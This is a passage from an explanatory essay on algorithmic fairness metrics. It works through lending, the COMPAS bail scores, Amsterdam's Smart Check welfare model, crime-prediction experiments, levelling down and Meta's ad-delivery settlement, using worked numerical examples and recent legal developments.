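Researchers have since confirmed in several settings that a rule can look fair when adopted but later become unfair or hurt the group it was meant to help. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) cites this work and instead examines when a fairer policy ends up costing the lender less.

Lending to an applicant with a 79% chance of repaying, just below the bank's break-even point, loses $50 on average. If she repays, her score rises, and her chance of repaying a second loan might then be 90%. That second loan would be worth $500 to the bank, and she has a 79% chance of reaching it, so the first loan brings in $395 of expected later profit. If she defaults, the bank refuses her next time and loses nothing more. Refusing her at the start would have earned the bank nothing in either round.

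Valdrighi and colleagues prove a general version of this for a Rawlsian policy, which tries to reduce the burden on the worse-off group and never lowers any group's approval rate. If lending to disadvantaged applicants at the break-even point leaves them cheaper to serve than refusing them would, giving fairness little or no weight is a mistake even for the lender. Some fairer policy would later be at least as good for both sides and better for one. A policy that aims at equality may refuse good applicants from the advantaged group, so the proof for it also requires the gain from one group to exceed the loss from the other. On American credit-score data, they found that policies with a small weight on fairness turned out worse than fairer ones.

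This qualifies Liu's warning without contradicting it. The argument works for people close to the break-even point, whereas statistical parity caused harm in the example by lending to people with a 10% chance of repaying. The same bank must also make the second loan, because otherwise it has paid to gain a customer who then borrows from a competitor.

Valdrighi and colleagues add that a lender's gain does not prove that the borrower has gained too. If a bank judges its model by accuracy, a default can raise that accuracy, because the model can then confidently reject an applicant it was unsure about before.

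### Assessing credit or building it

A lender has to decide whether its task is to assess people's present creditworthiness accurately or to help them build it. In the example, most people would get the same decision under either aim. The bank would lend to anyone with more than an 80% chance of repaying and refuse anyone with less than a two-thirds chance. The decision would differ only for the people in between, whose loans lose the bank money but help the borrowers on average.

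In lending, the formal conception of equal opportunity means assessing applicants accurately. The ability to repay a loan gives someone a claim to it, and a lender that ignores this ability risks harming the borrower. A lender that adopts this conception needs scores that are calibrated in every group and the same risk limit for everyone. If it instead thinks that everyone who would repay has an equal claim, including people whose records make them look risky, it needs true positive rate parity.

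Either way, the lender needs repayment data for each group, with some evidence about rejected applicants. It also has to know what its data mean. Hardt and colleagues describe two imaginary scores. One relies partly on something like the language a person speaks at home, which reveals their group, and the other is based on the person's income or wealth. They prove that the two can produce the same statistics on scores, groups and repayment, so the lender could not use any group metric to find out which score it has.

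One view treats credit as a means of building creditworthiness, since people get a good record largely by borrowing and repaying. If lenders once shut a group out, its members have weaker records for reasons they did not choose, and accurate assessment carries that exclusion forward. Rawlsians and luck egalitarians have reason to object to this. The measure that fits their objection is how much loans improve the disadvantaged group's finances, as in Liu's alternative. To measure that, the lender needs to follow borrowers after the loan and compare them with similar people who did not get one. Credit scores are a poor substitute for this comparison because they also rise for borrowers who skip meals to repay.

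Accurate assessment seems the better starting point for a commercial bank, because its owners or other customers pay for the loans that lose money. Building credit is a more natural aim for a public or community lender, which exists partly for that purpose. Statistical parity serves neither aim unless the gap in scores is mostly measurement error, and nobody in Luo's credit study chose it.

### The price of fairness as a frontier

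A lender can narrow the gap between two groups' approval rates without closing it completely. In the example, the most profitable rule leaves a gap of 40 percentage points. Lending to the 20 people in group B with a 70% chance of repaying halves the gap and costs $10,000. Closing the other half costs a further $70,000. These rules lie on a Pareto frontier, the set of options where improving either fairness or profit means giving up some of the other.

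In *Fairness vs Performance*, Wilms and Heitz (2026) describe what such frontiers look like for any yes-or-no decision based on a prediction. They prove that if a lender may treat groups separately and measures fairness with a single score, every rule on the frontier uses one fixed cut-off per group, applied to the chance of repayment. The result doesn't cover equalized odds, which involves two rates. An analyst can draw the frontier knowing only how the chances of repayment are distributed in each group. She can try every pair of cut-offs and discard any pair that another beats on both fairness and performance. Selective labels make this harder in lending, because the lender has little evidence about the people below its current cut-off, whom a fairer rule would reach.

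A frontier also shows only what the chosen metric measures. In the example, closing the second half of the gap turns an average gain of 11.5 points for group B into a loss of 5.5, yet it counts as progress towards fairness. Wilms and Heitz allow for this by letting the analyst count a loan as a benefit to people who repay and a harm to people who default. That creates a different problem. In one of their simulations, the way to equalize average benefit with the least loss to the decision maker was to accept the people in one group who were least likely to succeed and reject the most promising. Anyone who uses a frontier should therefore check which people each rule selects.

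They also examined an algorithm that reduced a gap between groups without access to the protected trait. It had learned to use the other data to imitate separate cut-offs, lower for one group and higher for the other. They ask whether this algorithm is discriminatory too if separate cut-offs are.

### American credit law in late 2026

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 originally banned lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status, and Congress added race, colour, religion, national origin, age and other grounds in 1976. Regulation B implements the act. From 1977 it included an "effects test", modelled on *Griggs*, which allowed disparate-impact claims against lenders. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which has been responsible for the regulation since 2011, proposed removing the test in November 2025. It issued the final rule on April 22, 2026, effective July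 21.

The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) reasons that the act's text doesn't mention disparate impact and lacks the wording about effects that the Supreme Court has relied on in other statutes. The Federal Reserve Board, which first wrote the regulation, had relied on congressional reports, including a 1976 Senate report that said courts and agencies could consider the effects of a lender's practices. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the act covers disparate impact, and Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* warns that courts may not accept the CFPB's reading.

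The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, as Berry (2026) reported in August in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

Disparate impact still matters for mortgages because the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) predicts that the rule will matter most for credit cards, car loans, personal loans and some business credit. State laws that recognize disparate impact also remain in force, and California's legislators have passed a bill to strengthen enforcement there, according to Place's *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement* (2026).

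The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued over the rule on October 29, their lawyers announced in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). It was the second such lawsuit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

The suit also challenges the narrowing of a ban on discouraging applicants. Lenders used to risk breaking the law if they avoided advertising or opening branches in Black neighbourhoods, but the ban now focuses on statements of intent to discriminate. None of the usual fairness metrics would reveal this kind of exclusion, since they count only people who apply.

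Separate cut-offs were legally doubtful long before 2026. A bank that sets a lower cut-off for Black applicants than for white ones treats people differently because of their race, which the act itself appears to forbid. Of the five rules in the credit-score study, only the race-blind one avoids this. The main exception was for special purpose credit programs, which let a lender reserve loans for a group that would otherwise get no credit or worse terms. For-profit lenders can no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to define that group, according to the CFPB's summary in *12 CFR Part 1002*. In August, seven agencies also withdrew their 2022 guidance encouraging such programs (Volkova, 2026, *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance*).

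A lender can still lower its cut-off for everyone. In the example, lending to all applicants with at least a 70% chance of repaying would reach the same 50 people in group B, and 90 more in group A whose scores should also rise slightly. The bank's profit would fall to $275,000, compared with $320,000 if it could extend lending only in group B. Better information about applicants near the cut-off would reduce that cost, because the bank could approve those who will repay without approving so many who won't.

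## How does the choice work out in bail decisions and welfare checks?

Employers and lenders distribute things that people want, but a court imposes a burden when it jails a defendant before trial, as does a welfare office when it goes through an applicant's bank statements. People facing these burdens mostly want to be left alone. What a claim to be left alone covers was the central issue in two well-documented cases, the American dispute over the risk score COMPAS and Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model for selecting welfare applications to investigate.

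### One score, two claims

COMPAS, made by Northpointe, scores defendants from 1 to 10, where 1 to 4 is low risk, 5 to 7 is medium and 8 to 10 is high. Broward County, Florida, used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. In 2016, ProPublica's *Machine Bias* compared two people arrested for petty theft. COMPAS rated Brisha Borden, a Black teenager, as high risk and Vernon Prater, an older white man with a more serious record, as low risk. Afterward, Borden was not charged with any new crimes, while Prater went to prison for eight years for breaking into a warehouse.

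Two people prove little, so the reporters also compared the scores of 7,214 defendants with their arrests over the next two years. In ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, they gave counts that lead to these rates:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest within two years (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Rated medium or high risk | 59% | 35% |
| Rated medium or high, among those with no new arrest (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
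| Rated low, among those with a new arrest (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
| New arrest, among those rated medium or high (predictive value) | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica argued from the error rates that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe replied that the score treated both races alike because a medium or high rating had about the same predictive value, or chance of rearrest, for each. Because the races had different rearrest rates, a score this inaccurate could not have equalized both the error rates and the predictive values.

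Each side relied on a moral claim. ProPublica's was that people who will not reoffend should not be treated as dangerous, and that this protection should be equally strong for every race. Northpointe's was that a judge should be able to read a score the same way for every defendant. ProPublica later quoted the observation that COMPAS might be unbiased "from the perspective of the sentencer" but biased from the defendant's. It also quoted the law professor Danielle Citron, who said that due process exists to prevent false accusations. Her point also applies to white defendants, since 41% of those COMPAS rated medium or high risk had no new arrest.

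Northpointe also objected that counting medium scores as "higher risk" inflated the false positives. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* answered that the disparity was starker when only high scores counted. The false positive rates were then 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants. The ratio between the rates rose from about two to about three, but the gap shrank from 21 percentage points to 11.

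The same response misinterprets likelihood ratios, which divide the true positive rate by the false positive rate and come to 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for white ones. It infers that a white defendant with a higher score is more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with a higher score, but the predictive values are 59% for white defendants and 63% for Black defendants. A likelihood ratio measures how much a rating should change an estimate of risk, and the estimate for Black defendants starts higher. The lower ratio does mean that COMPAS was worse at distinguishing Black defendants who would reoffend from those who would not.

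*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the data included too many reoffenders, which raised the two-year rearrest rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error barely affects the false positive and false negative rates, but it does affect predictive values. If the surplus reoffenders were spread evenly across races and scores, the true predictive values were about 54% for Black defendants and 50% for white defendants. The racial gap in false positives and the rough predictive parity both remain after the correction, but COMPAS looks less useful to a judge.

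Broward County's use of the score also conflicted with Northpointe's principle that a score should mean the same for everyone. Of the women COMPAS rated high risk, 47.5% reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of the men. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but the county did not use it. Following the principle can therefore require treating men and women differently.

ProPublica's principle has a drawback too. Suppose the county had lowered the false positive rate for Black defendants to 23% by moving some of them, at random, from the higher ratings to the low rating. This would have helped 384 people who were not arrested again and 653 who were. Raising the cut-off for Black defendants to reach the same rate would probably have helped fewer people who were arrested again, because it would have moved those with the lowest scores first. But it would have treated defendants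 with the same score differently because of their race.

### What a rearrest records

The COMPAS recidivism score is meant to predict whether a defendant will commit a new offence within two years. A bail decision concerns only the time before trial, which is usually shorter, and also whether the defendant will come to court. COMPAS has a separate score for failure to appear, but ProPublica did not analyse it.

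The label also depends on the police. It leaves out offenders they never catch and includes innocent people they arrest. A 2013 study of another risk score, which ProPublica quotes, suggested that bias in the justice system might distort the measurement of "true" recidivism. To see how much this could matter, suppose that police caught every Black defendant who reoffended but missed a fifth of the white ones, whatever their scores. The gaps in the Broward data would change as follows:

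| Black rate minus white rate | Recorded | With the missing offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | +12 points | +2 points |
| Share rated medium or high | +24 points | +24 points |
| False positive rate | +21 points | +27 points |
| False negative rate | −20 points | −20 points |
| Predictive value | +4 points | −11 points |

Nobody knows the real number of missing offenders, but the direction of the changes is informative. Statistical parity is unaffected, and the false negative rates stay the same because the missing offenders have the same mix of scores as the other offenders. Predictive parity disappears, since 74% of the white defendants with higher ratings would have reoffended, compared with 63% of the Black ones. The gap in false positive rates widens because some white "false positives" were offenders whom nobody caught. Under this kind of unequal policing, the label problem weakens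 Northpointe's defence more than ProPublica's complaint. The result could differ if high scores led police to watch people more closely.

Arrests for violent crime probably depend less on where police patrol than other arrests do, because victims often report the crime. On the separate COMPAS score for violence, the false positive rates were 38% for Black defendants and 18% for white ones, and the predictive values were 21% and 17%. The dispute would have been much the same with this label. However, about four out of five people with a higher rating had no new arrest for violence.

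### Does equal opportunity apply to jail?

Philosophers developed the conceptions of equal opportunity for competitions, such as admission to a training programme with 70 places, which must turn some applicants away. Bail is not a competition, because a court can release one defendant without jailing another. Equality alone is also not enough, because a court could achieve it by jailing everyone.

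The principle of desert is a poor fit for pretrial detention. People deserve punishment for what they have done, and a court has not yet established that before trial. The rearrest that COMPAS predicts has not happened either. The 1,369 Black defendants whom it correctly rated as higher risk had therefore done no more to deserve jail before trial than the 805 whom it wrongly rated that way. A desert theorist would also object that age, which nobody chooses, was the strongest predictor of a higher score. Defendants under 25 were 2.5 times as likely to get one as middle-aged defendants with similar records.

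Rights and public safety carry more weight in bail decisions. In *United States v. Salerno* (1987), the Supreme Court allowed judges to detain dangerous defendants, but it described detention before trial as a "carefully limited exception" to liberty. A court that follows this principle must decide how likely and how serious a crime must be before it may jail a defendant to prevent it. The court also has some duty to protect the people a released defendant might hurt. If it jailed everyone with a medium or high score for violence, about four out of five of them would not have been arrested for violence in the next two years if released. Making that proportion equal for both races would not justify jailing them all.

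Equal opportunity seems to have the smaller role of ruling out a stricter threshold for one group and keeping people's origins from raising their chance of jail. Money bail plainly violates this principle, because a defendant whose family can pay goes home while another who poses the same risk stays in jail. This comes closer to Rawls's concern with social origin than any difference in error rates does.

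American bail practice has moved in different directions since 2016. New Jersey almost stopped using money bail in 2017 and adopted the Public Safety Assessment, which separately predicts failure to appear, a new arrest before trial and a new violent arrest. These outcomes fit the bail decision better than a two-year forecast does, but two of the three are still arrests. In 2020 California's voters rejected a law that would have replaced money bail with risk assessment, and the Pretrial Justice Institute, a reform group that had promoted such tools, withdrew its support because of racial inequality. Illinois abolished money bail in 2023. Prosecutors there must prove that detention is necessary, and a risk score cannot be the only reason for it.

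### Amsterdam chooses a metric

Dutch officials had strong reasons to worry about false alarms. After using an algorithm to profile parents who claimed childcare benefits, the national government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 of them of fraud. Most were migrants or migrants' children, and the cabinet resigned over the scandal in 2021. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), Amsterdam wanted its own model, Smart Check, to avoid such mistakes.

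Smart Check scored welfare applications on 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets and earlier benefits. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations and left out gender, nationality and age. Staff reviewed the applications it flagged and could pass them to investigators, who may demand bank statements, summon applicants or visit their homes. More than half of such investigations find nothing wrong. Applicants may have to wait for money during an investigation.

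The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. As Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains, it therefore chose to equalize the false positive share:

**false positive share = FP / everyone in the group**

This differs from the false positive rate, which divides by only those who did nothing to warrant an investigation. The city rejected the false discovery rate, the share of flags that are wrong, because it thought that measure was about efficiency and not about the effect on vulnerable groups. The first version of the model gave these results:

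| | Dutch citizens | Non-citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False discovery rate | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The pattern resembles that of COMPAS. The model flagged non-citizens more often than citizens and wrongly flagged more of them, but its flags were also correct more often for non-citizens.

The chosen metric does not quite match the city's reason for choosing it. The figures imply that 47% of citizens' applications and 60% of non-citizens' applications warranted investigation. If the city had reduced the non-citizens' false positive share to the citizens' 13.7%, the non-citizens' false positive rate would still have been 34%, compared with 25.9% for citizens, because a smaller share of non-citizen applicants were blameless. If the claim to be left alone belongs to applicants who have done nothing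 wrong, false positive rate parity fits that claim better.

Amsterdam's data scientists reached that conclusion for another model, which helps choose which suspected illegal holiday rentals to investigate. The City of Amsterdam reports that they used a fairness tree, reasoned that investigations burden citizens, and chose false positive rate parity. They would accept a ratio of 0.8 to 1.25 between groups' false positive rates.

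The false positive share does have a practical advantage. The city can calculate it from the flagged applications alone, whereas the false positive rate also depends on applications it does not normally investigate.

### Reweighting and the live pilot

Before using the model on anyone, the city ran it on about a year of past applications, and experts rechecked the ones it flagged. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women. The city also examined its caseworkers, who more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

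To correct the model, the data scientists reweighted its training data. Suppose that past investigators found problems with 40 of 100 Western applicants and 60 of 100 non-Western ones. In the standard method, each problem case counts 1.25 times if the applicant is Western and 0.83 times if not, so both groups appear to have 50. Cases without problems get the opposite weights. This works well if biased investigators created the gap, but it overcorrects if the gap was real.

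In testing, the reweighted model had nearly equal false positive shares for Western and non-Western applicants. But the gap in false discovery rates grew, and so did the gap between full-time parents and everyone else, to the parents' disadvantage. The city had not checked the results for parents.

The live pilot ran in the spring and summer of 2023. *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering* (Çapkurt, 2025) reports that the model scored 1,582 applications and flagged 408. It wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than non-Dutch applicants. Both differences were the reverse of those in the first test.

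It is hard to know how much of this difference was chance. If half the flags were wrong and equal numbers of women and men applied, a 22% difference would mean that about 112 women and 92 men were wrongly flagged. The significance formula from the hiring tests gives 1.5, below the required 1.96, and the same difference would need about 2,650 applications to be significant. So the project manager's request for another year of testing was reasonable on statistical grounds, though it would have exposed more applicants to a model that might be biased.

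Accounts of the model's accuracy conflict. The City of Amsterdam reports that the model seemed to outperform the old method and produced fewer false positives. Lighthouse Reports found that it mostly led to more investigations and was hardly better at finding applications that warranted one. It adds that the model had replaced the caseworkers' selection during the pilot, so nobody could compare the two on the same applications. The threshold for flagging an application was probably also too low. Over half of the training cases had warranted investigation, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people they dealt with. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags, but the low threshold does not explain why the bias changed direction.

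### Objections that no metric answers

The city had consulted its Participation Council, a body of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates, in late 2021. In March 2022 the council advised stopping the project. It considered the use of age as a sign of fraud discriminatory, and it objected to the lack of transparency and democratic control. It also thought processing so much personal data was disproportionate, because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. At that rate, even if the pilot had caught every fraudulent application, at most 12% of its flags would have been for fraud, and the rest would have been for applications with honest mistakes or no problems.

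The city removed age and some other variables but continued with the model. It treated the council's advice mainly as a way to improve the model, although most of the objections were to having a model at all. Equalizing false positive shares could not address the objection that the city had no right to profile people.

Dutch law addresses some of these concerns. According to Çapkurt, courts allow risk profiling of welfare recipients under a general power to investigate, but the authorities must be able to explain their reasons to anyone they single out. It is unclear whether Amsterdam told the people it flagged.

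In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city could not rule out discrimination with certainty. Çapkurt objects that nobody can ever do so, and that the alderman should have asked how much bias is acceptable. The city had spent about €500,000, and it went back to caseworkers whose decisions its own analysis had found to be biased. Stopping may have been right, but applicants still needed protection from unequal treatment, and the council members had long said that the existing system discriminated.

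### Who has a claim to be left alone?

In both cases a false alarm falls on the person judged, but missed cases fall on different people. When a court releases a dangerous defendant, somebody else may get hurt. When a welfare office overlooks a mistake, the public pays, but the recipient may later have to repay the money. Amsterdam expected Smart Check to spare up to 125 people from debt collection. The right metric depends on what grounds the claim to be left alone:

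| Ground of the claim | In bail | In welfare checks | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing to warrant the burden | The defendant would not offend | The application is in order | False positive rate parity |
| Posing no more risk than people left alone | Others with the same risk go free | Others with the same risk escape a check | Calibration and one threshold |
| Belonging to a group with its share of needless suspicion | The group has enough needless detentions | The group has enough needless checks | Equal false positive shares |
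| Having a right against the state | The presumption of innocence | Privacy | Limits on burdening anyone |

False positive rate parity seems better suited to welfare checks than to bail. An application is already either in order or not when the city decides, and an investigator can usually find out which. In a bail decision, no one yet knows whether the defendant will offend, and jailing him prevents anyone from finding out. A court therefore has more reason to use calibrated scores with a single high threshold, provided the label records danger and not just police attention. To measure its false positive rate, a welfare office would have to investigate a random sample of unflagged applications, which would burden some honest people to protect others.

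A voluntary Dutch guideline published in 2026 starts with a simpler check, statistical parity. According to *Fair profiling with algorithms?* (2026) by TNO, a research organization that helped write the guideline, public bodies should compare a group's share of the people selected with its share of the population, and justify or correct any large difference. This check would have drawn attention to Smart Check's first version even if the old investigations were biased, but it cannot show whether the people selected had done anything wrong.

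Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city against Smart Check, suggested using an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but do not apply. The city would then be offering a benefit, so it would have good reason to compare true positive rates instead.

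## What goes wrong with a badly matched metric, and with a well-matched one?

A metric's assumptions about claims, labels and harms hold only in some settings. False positive rate parity may suit welfare investigations, but it would not serve the purpose of de Zwart's proposed search for people who don't claim the welfare they are owed.

### An experiment with crime predictions

Heidari and colleagues tried to show the harm a mismatch can do, using data on 1,994 American communities. They trained linear models to predict each community's rate of violent crime, hypothesizing that such predictions affect policing, property values and investment. They scaled the rates from 0 to 1, with 1 meaning the least crime. They divided the communities into two groups, those where more than half the residents were Black, Hispanic or Asian and those with a white majority.

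They compared two ways of training a model. The first maximized the average utility of whichever group was worse off, within a limit on prediction error. The second, from earlier research, controlled the gap between the groups' residuals (the differences between predicted and actual values). For a model that predicts numbers, these gaps correspond to unequal false positive and false negative rates. The second method quickly closed the gaps but left the worse-off group with much lower utility than the first method did.

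The utility functions were invented, as the paper says plainly. With y for the actual value and ŷ for the prediction, they were:

majority-white communities: utility = 1 + 0.5ŷy − 0.5ŷ

other communities: utility = 1 + 3ŷy + 2ŷ − y

Under these formulas, a more favourable prediction always helps a minority community and never helps a majority-white one. If every prediction were correct, every majority-white community would have a utility of at most 1 and every minority community a utility of at least 1. The "disadvantaged" group would then be the majority-white communities, which is surely not what most readers of the paper expect.

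A method that maximizes the worse-off group's utility is also bound to do well when results are measured by utility. The experiment illustrates that closing an error gap doesn't guarantee anyone's welfare. The size of the loss depends on the invented formulas, so it isn't evidence of how crime predictions affect real neighbourhoods.

### Four false assumptions

Statistical parity assumes that everyone has an equal claim. Suppose a city has 60 flats to let, and 100 people apply from each of two districts. In the east 60 applicants are homeless, and in the west 20 are. The rest have homes but want bigger ones. Giving each district 30 flats satisfies parity, but it leaves at least 30 homeless people in the east without a flat, while at least 10 flats in the west go to people who already have a home.

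Other metrics depend on the label recording the claim. Imagine a school where 20 boys and 20 girls struggle to read. Teachers refer all the boys for help but only 10 of the girls, because the others are quiet in class. A model trained on these referrals selects 16 of the referred boys, 8 of the referred girls and nobody else. The true positive rate, calculated from the referrals, is 80% for both sexes, but the model selects only 40% of the girls who need help.

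A metric may also count selection as a benefit when it is sometimes a burden. Suppose a debt charity phones 40 of every 100 people in each of two groups. In the first group, 30 of those 40 welcome the call, and in the second, 10 do. The charity has given both groups equal attention, but it has bothered 10% of the first group and 30% of the second. *Signed Exposure* (2026) proves that one policy cannot equalize both attention and the burden of unwanted attention unless the people contacted in each group are equally receptive on average.

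Baumann and colleagues describe a case where this assumption hurts both groups. A new drug cures cancer but causes severe side effects in some patients, more often in a minority group under-represented in the drug's trials. Over the next year, an untreated patient loses the equivalent of 0.4 healthy years, a treated patient with side effects loses 0.8, and a treated patient without them loses nothing. The drug is therefore worth taking only if the chance of avoiding side effects is above 50%. To equalize treatment rates, the hospital might treat a minority patient whose chance is 30%, raising her expected loss from 0.4 to 0.56. It might also refuse to treat a majority patient whose chance is 70%, raising his from 0.24 to 0.4.

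Finally, an auditor may compare the wrong groups. Suppose software scores recorded job interviews for 100 men and 100 women, and 40 of each have a strong regional accent. The software passes 45 of the 60 men without the accent and 5 of the 40 with it, and the numbers for women are the same. Half of each sex passes, so an audit by sex finds no disparity, although applicants with the accent are only a sixth as likely to pass as the others. Baumann and his co-authors would compare socially salient groups whose membership plausibly affects the prediction or the outcome, at least weakly. To follow this advice, an auditor needs to know something about the system before choosing the groups.

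### When the metric becomes the target

Even a well-chosen metric can stop being useful once someone optimizes for it. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern phrased Goodhart's law as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Weerts and colleagues argue that anyone who trains a model under a fairness constraint assumes an exception to this law. They examine Hardt's method of enforcing equalized odds, which sets two cut-offs for a group and uses a lottery to decide for people who score between them.

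Suppose a hospital's model detects a disease better in group A because it learned mostly from A's records. The hospital believes that patients in B have an equal claim to an accurate diagnosis, so it chooses equalized odds. It can't make the model more accurate for B, but it can make its decisions about A worse. If it treats a random 75% of the patients in A whom the model flags and 25% of those it clears, the results are:

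| | A before | A after | B before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sick people treated | 45 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 35 of 50 |
| Healthy people treated | 5 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 15 of 50 |

Ten more sick people in A go without treatment, and ten more healthy people get treatment they don't need. Patients in B still get the poor diagnoses that made the original gap unfair. With the gap gone, the hospital also loses a useful warning that it needs better data on B.

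Weerts and her co-authors add that a lottery can treat two identical patients differently, which makes it hard to hold anyone accountable. The method is meant to randomize only uncertain cases, but a model's scores may not reliably identify them. Nothing limits how wide the range of randomized scores can be, either, so in an extreme case everyone in a group could be subject to the lottery.

Enforcing a metric is not always harmful. When a company has few interviews to give, rejecting someone in group A frees a place for someone in group B. If prejudiced managers have lowered everyone's appraisal scores in B by about the same amount, a lower threshold for B can correct the error. But if a disease causes fewer symptoms in B, enforcing equal treatment rates makes doctors treat more people in B without knowing who would benefit. An algorithm given only the gap between the groups can't distinguish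 these situations.

### Levelling down

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, trace such losses to the usual way of building fair models. A model satisfies statistical parity if it selects the same share of each group, whether that share is everybody, nobody or anything in between, so developers look for the most accurate model that is equal enough. The way to close a gap that loses the least accuracy is to change the model's least certain decisions, raising one group's rate and lowering the other's.

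Their example is software that misses more future lung cancers among Black patients than among white ones. A hospital can narrow the gap by having the software flag more borderline Black patients, which leads to some needless scans, until flagging more would reduce accuracy too much. If a gap remains, the hospital can close it only by flagging fewer white patients, which leaves more cancers undetected and helps no Black patient.

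Mittelstadt and his co-authors ran standard examples from two popular toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, and found that both narrowed gaps partly by lowering the better-off group's rates. The paper acknowledges that this doesn't prove the reductions were unnecessary. Fairness reports seldom help answer that question because they usually give only the size of the gap. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) provides stronger evidence from tests of several methods on four prediction tasks from American census data. Thresholds set for equalized odds lowered accuracy by 13.3 percentage points, both in the whole population and in the worst-served combination of race and sex.

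Making a group worse off can serve a purpose. Benton County in Oregon stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the courts had settled whether same-sex couples could marry. Same-sex couples understood this as support, and it was temporary. Mittelstadt and his co-authors suggest that a developer might similarly withhold good performance from the largest group of customers until a company makes its product work for everyone. That would be a deliberate tactic with a stated goal, whereas most levelling down in machine learning is a side effect that nobody notices.

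As a remedy, they propose minimum rate constraints, which require each group's rate to reach some floor, so lowering a group's rate never brings a model closer to the target. On census income data, raising the floor for positive predictions increased women's rate until it matched men's, and then both rose together. Accuracy was usually lower than with ordinary parity methods at the same level of equality.

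A floor still has to apply to the right rate. If the training programme required a selection rate of at least 50% in each group, it would need 30 more places for B, and only one or two of the extra people would finish the course. A floor on the true positive rate would make more sense if the people with a claim to a place are those who would finish.

### A legal target for advertisements

In 2022, Meta settled a discrimination case with the US Justice Department by agreeing to change how it shows housing advertisements. The settlement compares each group's share of an ad's views with an expected share, which is the group's share of all recent ad views among the people eligible to see it:

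variance = ½ × the sum over groups of |expected share − actual share|

If men and women should each get half the views but men get 40%, the variance is 10%. The variance by race has to stay within 10% for 81% of ads with at least 1,000 views.

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) point out in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* that these terms count views instead of people. An ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to a single woman could have a variance of zero. The terms also count every ad equally, so Meta could meet the target while exempting its largest campaigns. In a sample of political ads, the biggest 19% accounted for about 79% of all views. The study does not establish that Meta uses these loopholes.

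They then ran 36 pairs of ads, each with and without Meta's correction. The correction worked by the settlement's measure, since variance by race fell from above 10% to below it in all 18 pairs that tested race. But the corrected ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12%. In four of six comparisons for a hair product, fewer people in both groups saw the corrected ad. The two versions of each ad had to go to different audiences, so competition from other advertisers could explain part of the difference.

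Splitting the advertiser's budget instead reached more people in every group at lower cost, so the loss was avoidable. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) found a simpler safeguard in simulations. Requiring the platform to show the ad as many times as it would have without the fairness rule puts the burden of fairness on the platform rather than on its users.

### What averages can hide

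A decision-maker can satisfy statistical parity by deliberately picking weak members of a group. Individual fairness was meant to prevent this abuse, called token selection. A director hostile to group B could admit 35 people the model accepts from A and 35 it rejects from B. About 28 of the trainees from A would finish, but fewer than two from B. Comparing the predictive values, 80% for A and 5% for B, would expose her.

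A model can also combine two biases that cancel out, for example by favouring a group on one feature and penalizing it on another. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* proposes a test for this. An auditor works out how much each feature contributed to each decision, then trains a second model to predict people's groups from those contributions. If the predictions are better than chance, the first model is treating the groups differently, even if their selection rates match.

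Averages can also conceal harm to people who belong to two groups at once. Suppose a company selects applicants like this:

| | Women | Men | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 10 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 50 of 100 |
| White | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 50 of 100 |
| Total | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 100 of 200 |

Separate audits by race and by sex show perfect parity, yet Black women and white men are only a quarter as likely to be selected as Black men and white women. The computer scientist Michael Kearns and others call this fairness gerrymandering. Similarly, the pooled hiring figures did not show failures at particular positions.

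Checking every subgroup creates a different problem, because results for small subgroups vary by chance. In Tomar's audits, equalized-odds thresholds often narrowed a gap by race or by sex. In 94.2% of those cases, either the gap between subgroups defined by both race and sex widened or accuracy fell in the worst-served subgroup. But rerunning an ordinary model with a different random seed produced the same pattern 55% of the time. Most of the cases where a gap narrowed also lost more accuracy than an auditor would have accepted. Among the few with an acceptable loss, the figure was 61.7%, which is not clearly above the 55% baseline. An auditor therefore needs to know how much a subgroup's results vary by chance before treating a drop as harm.

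### Objections to choosing among metrics

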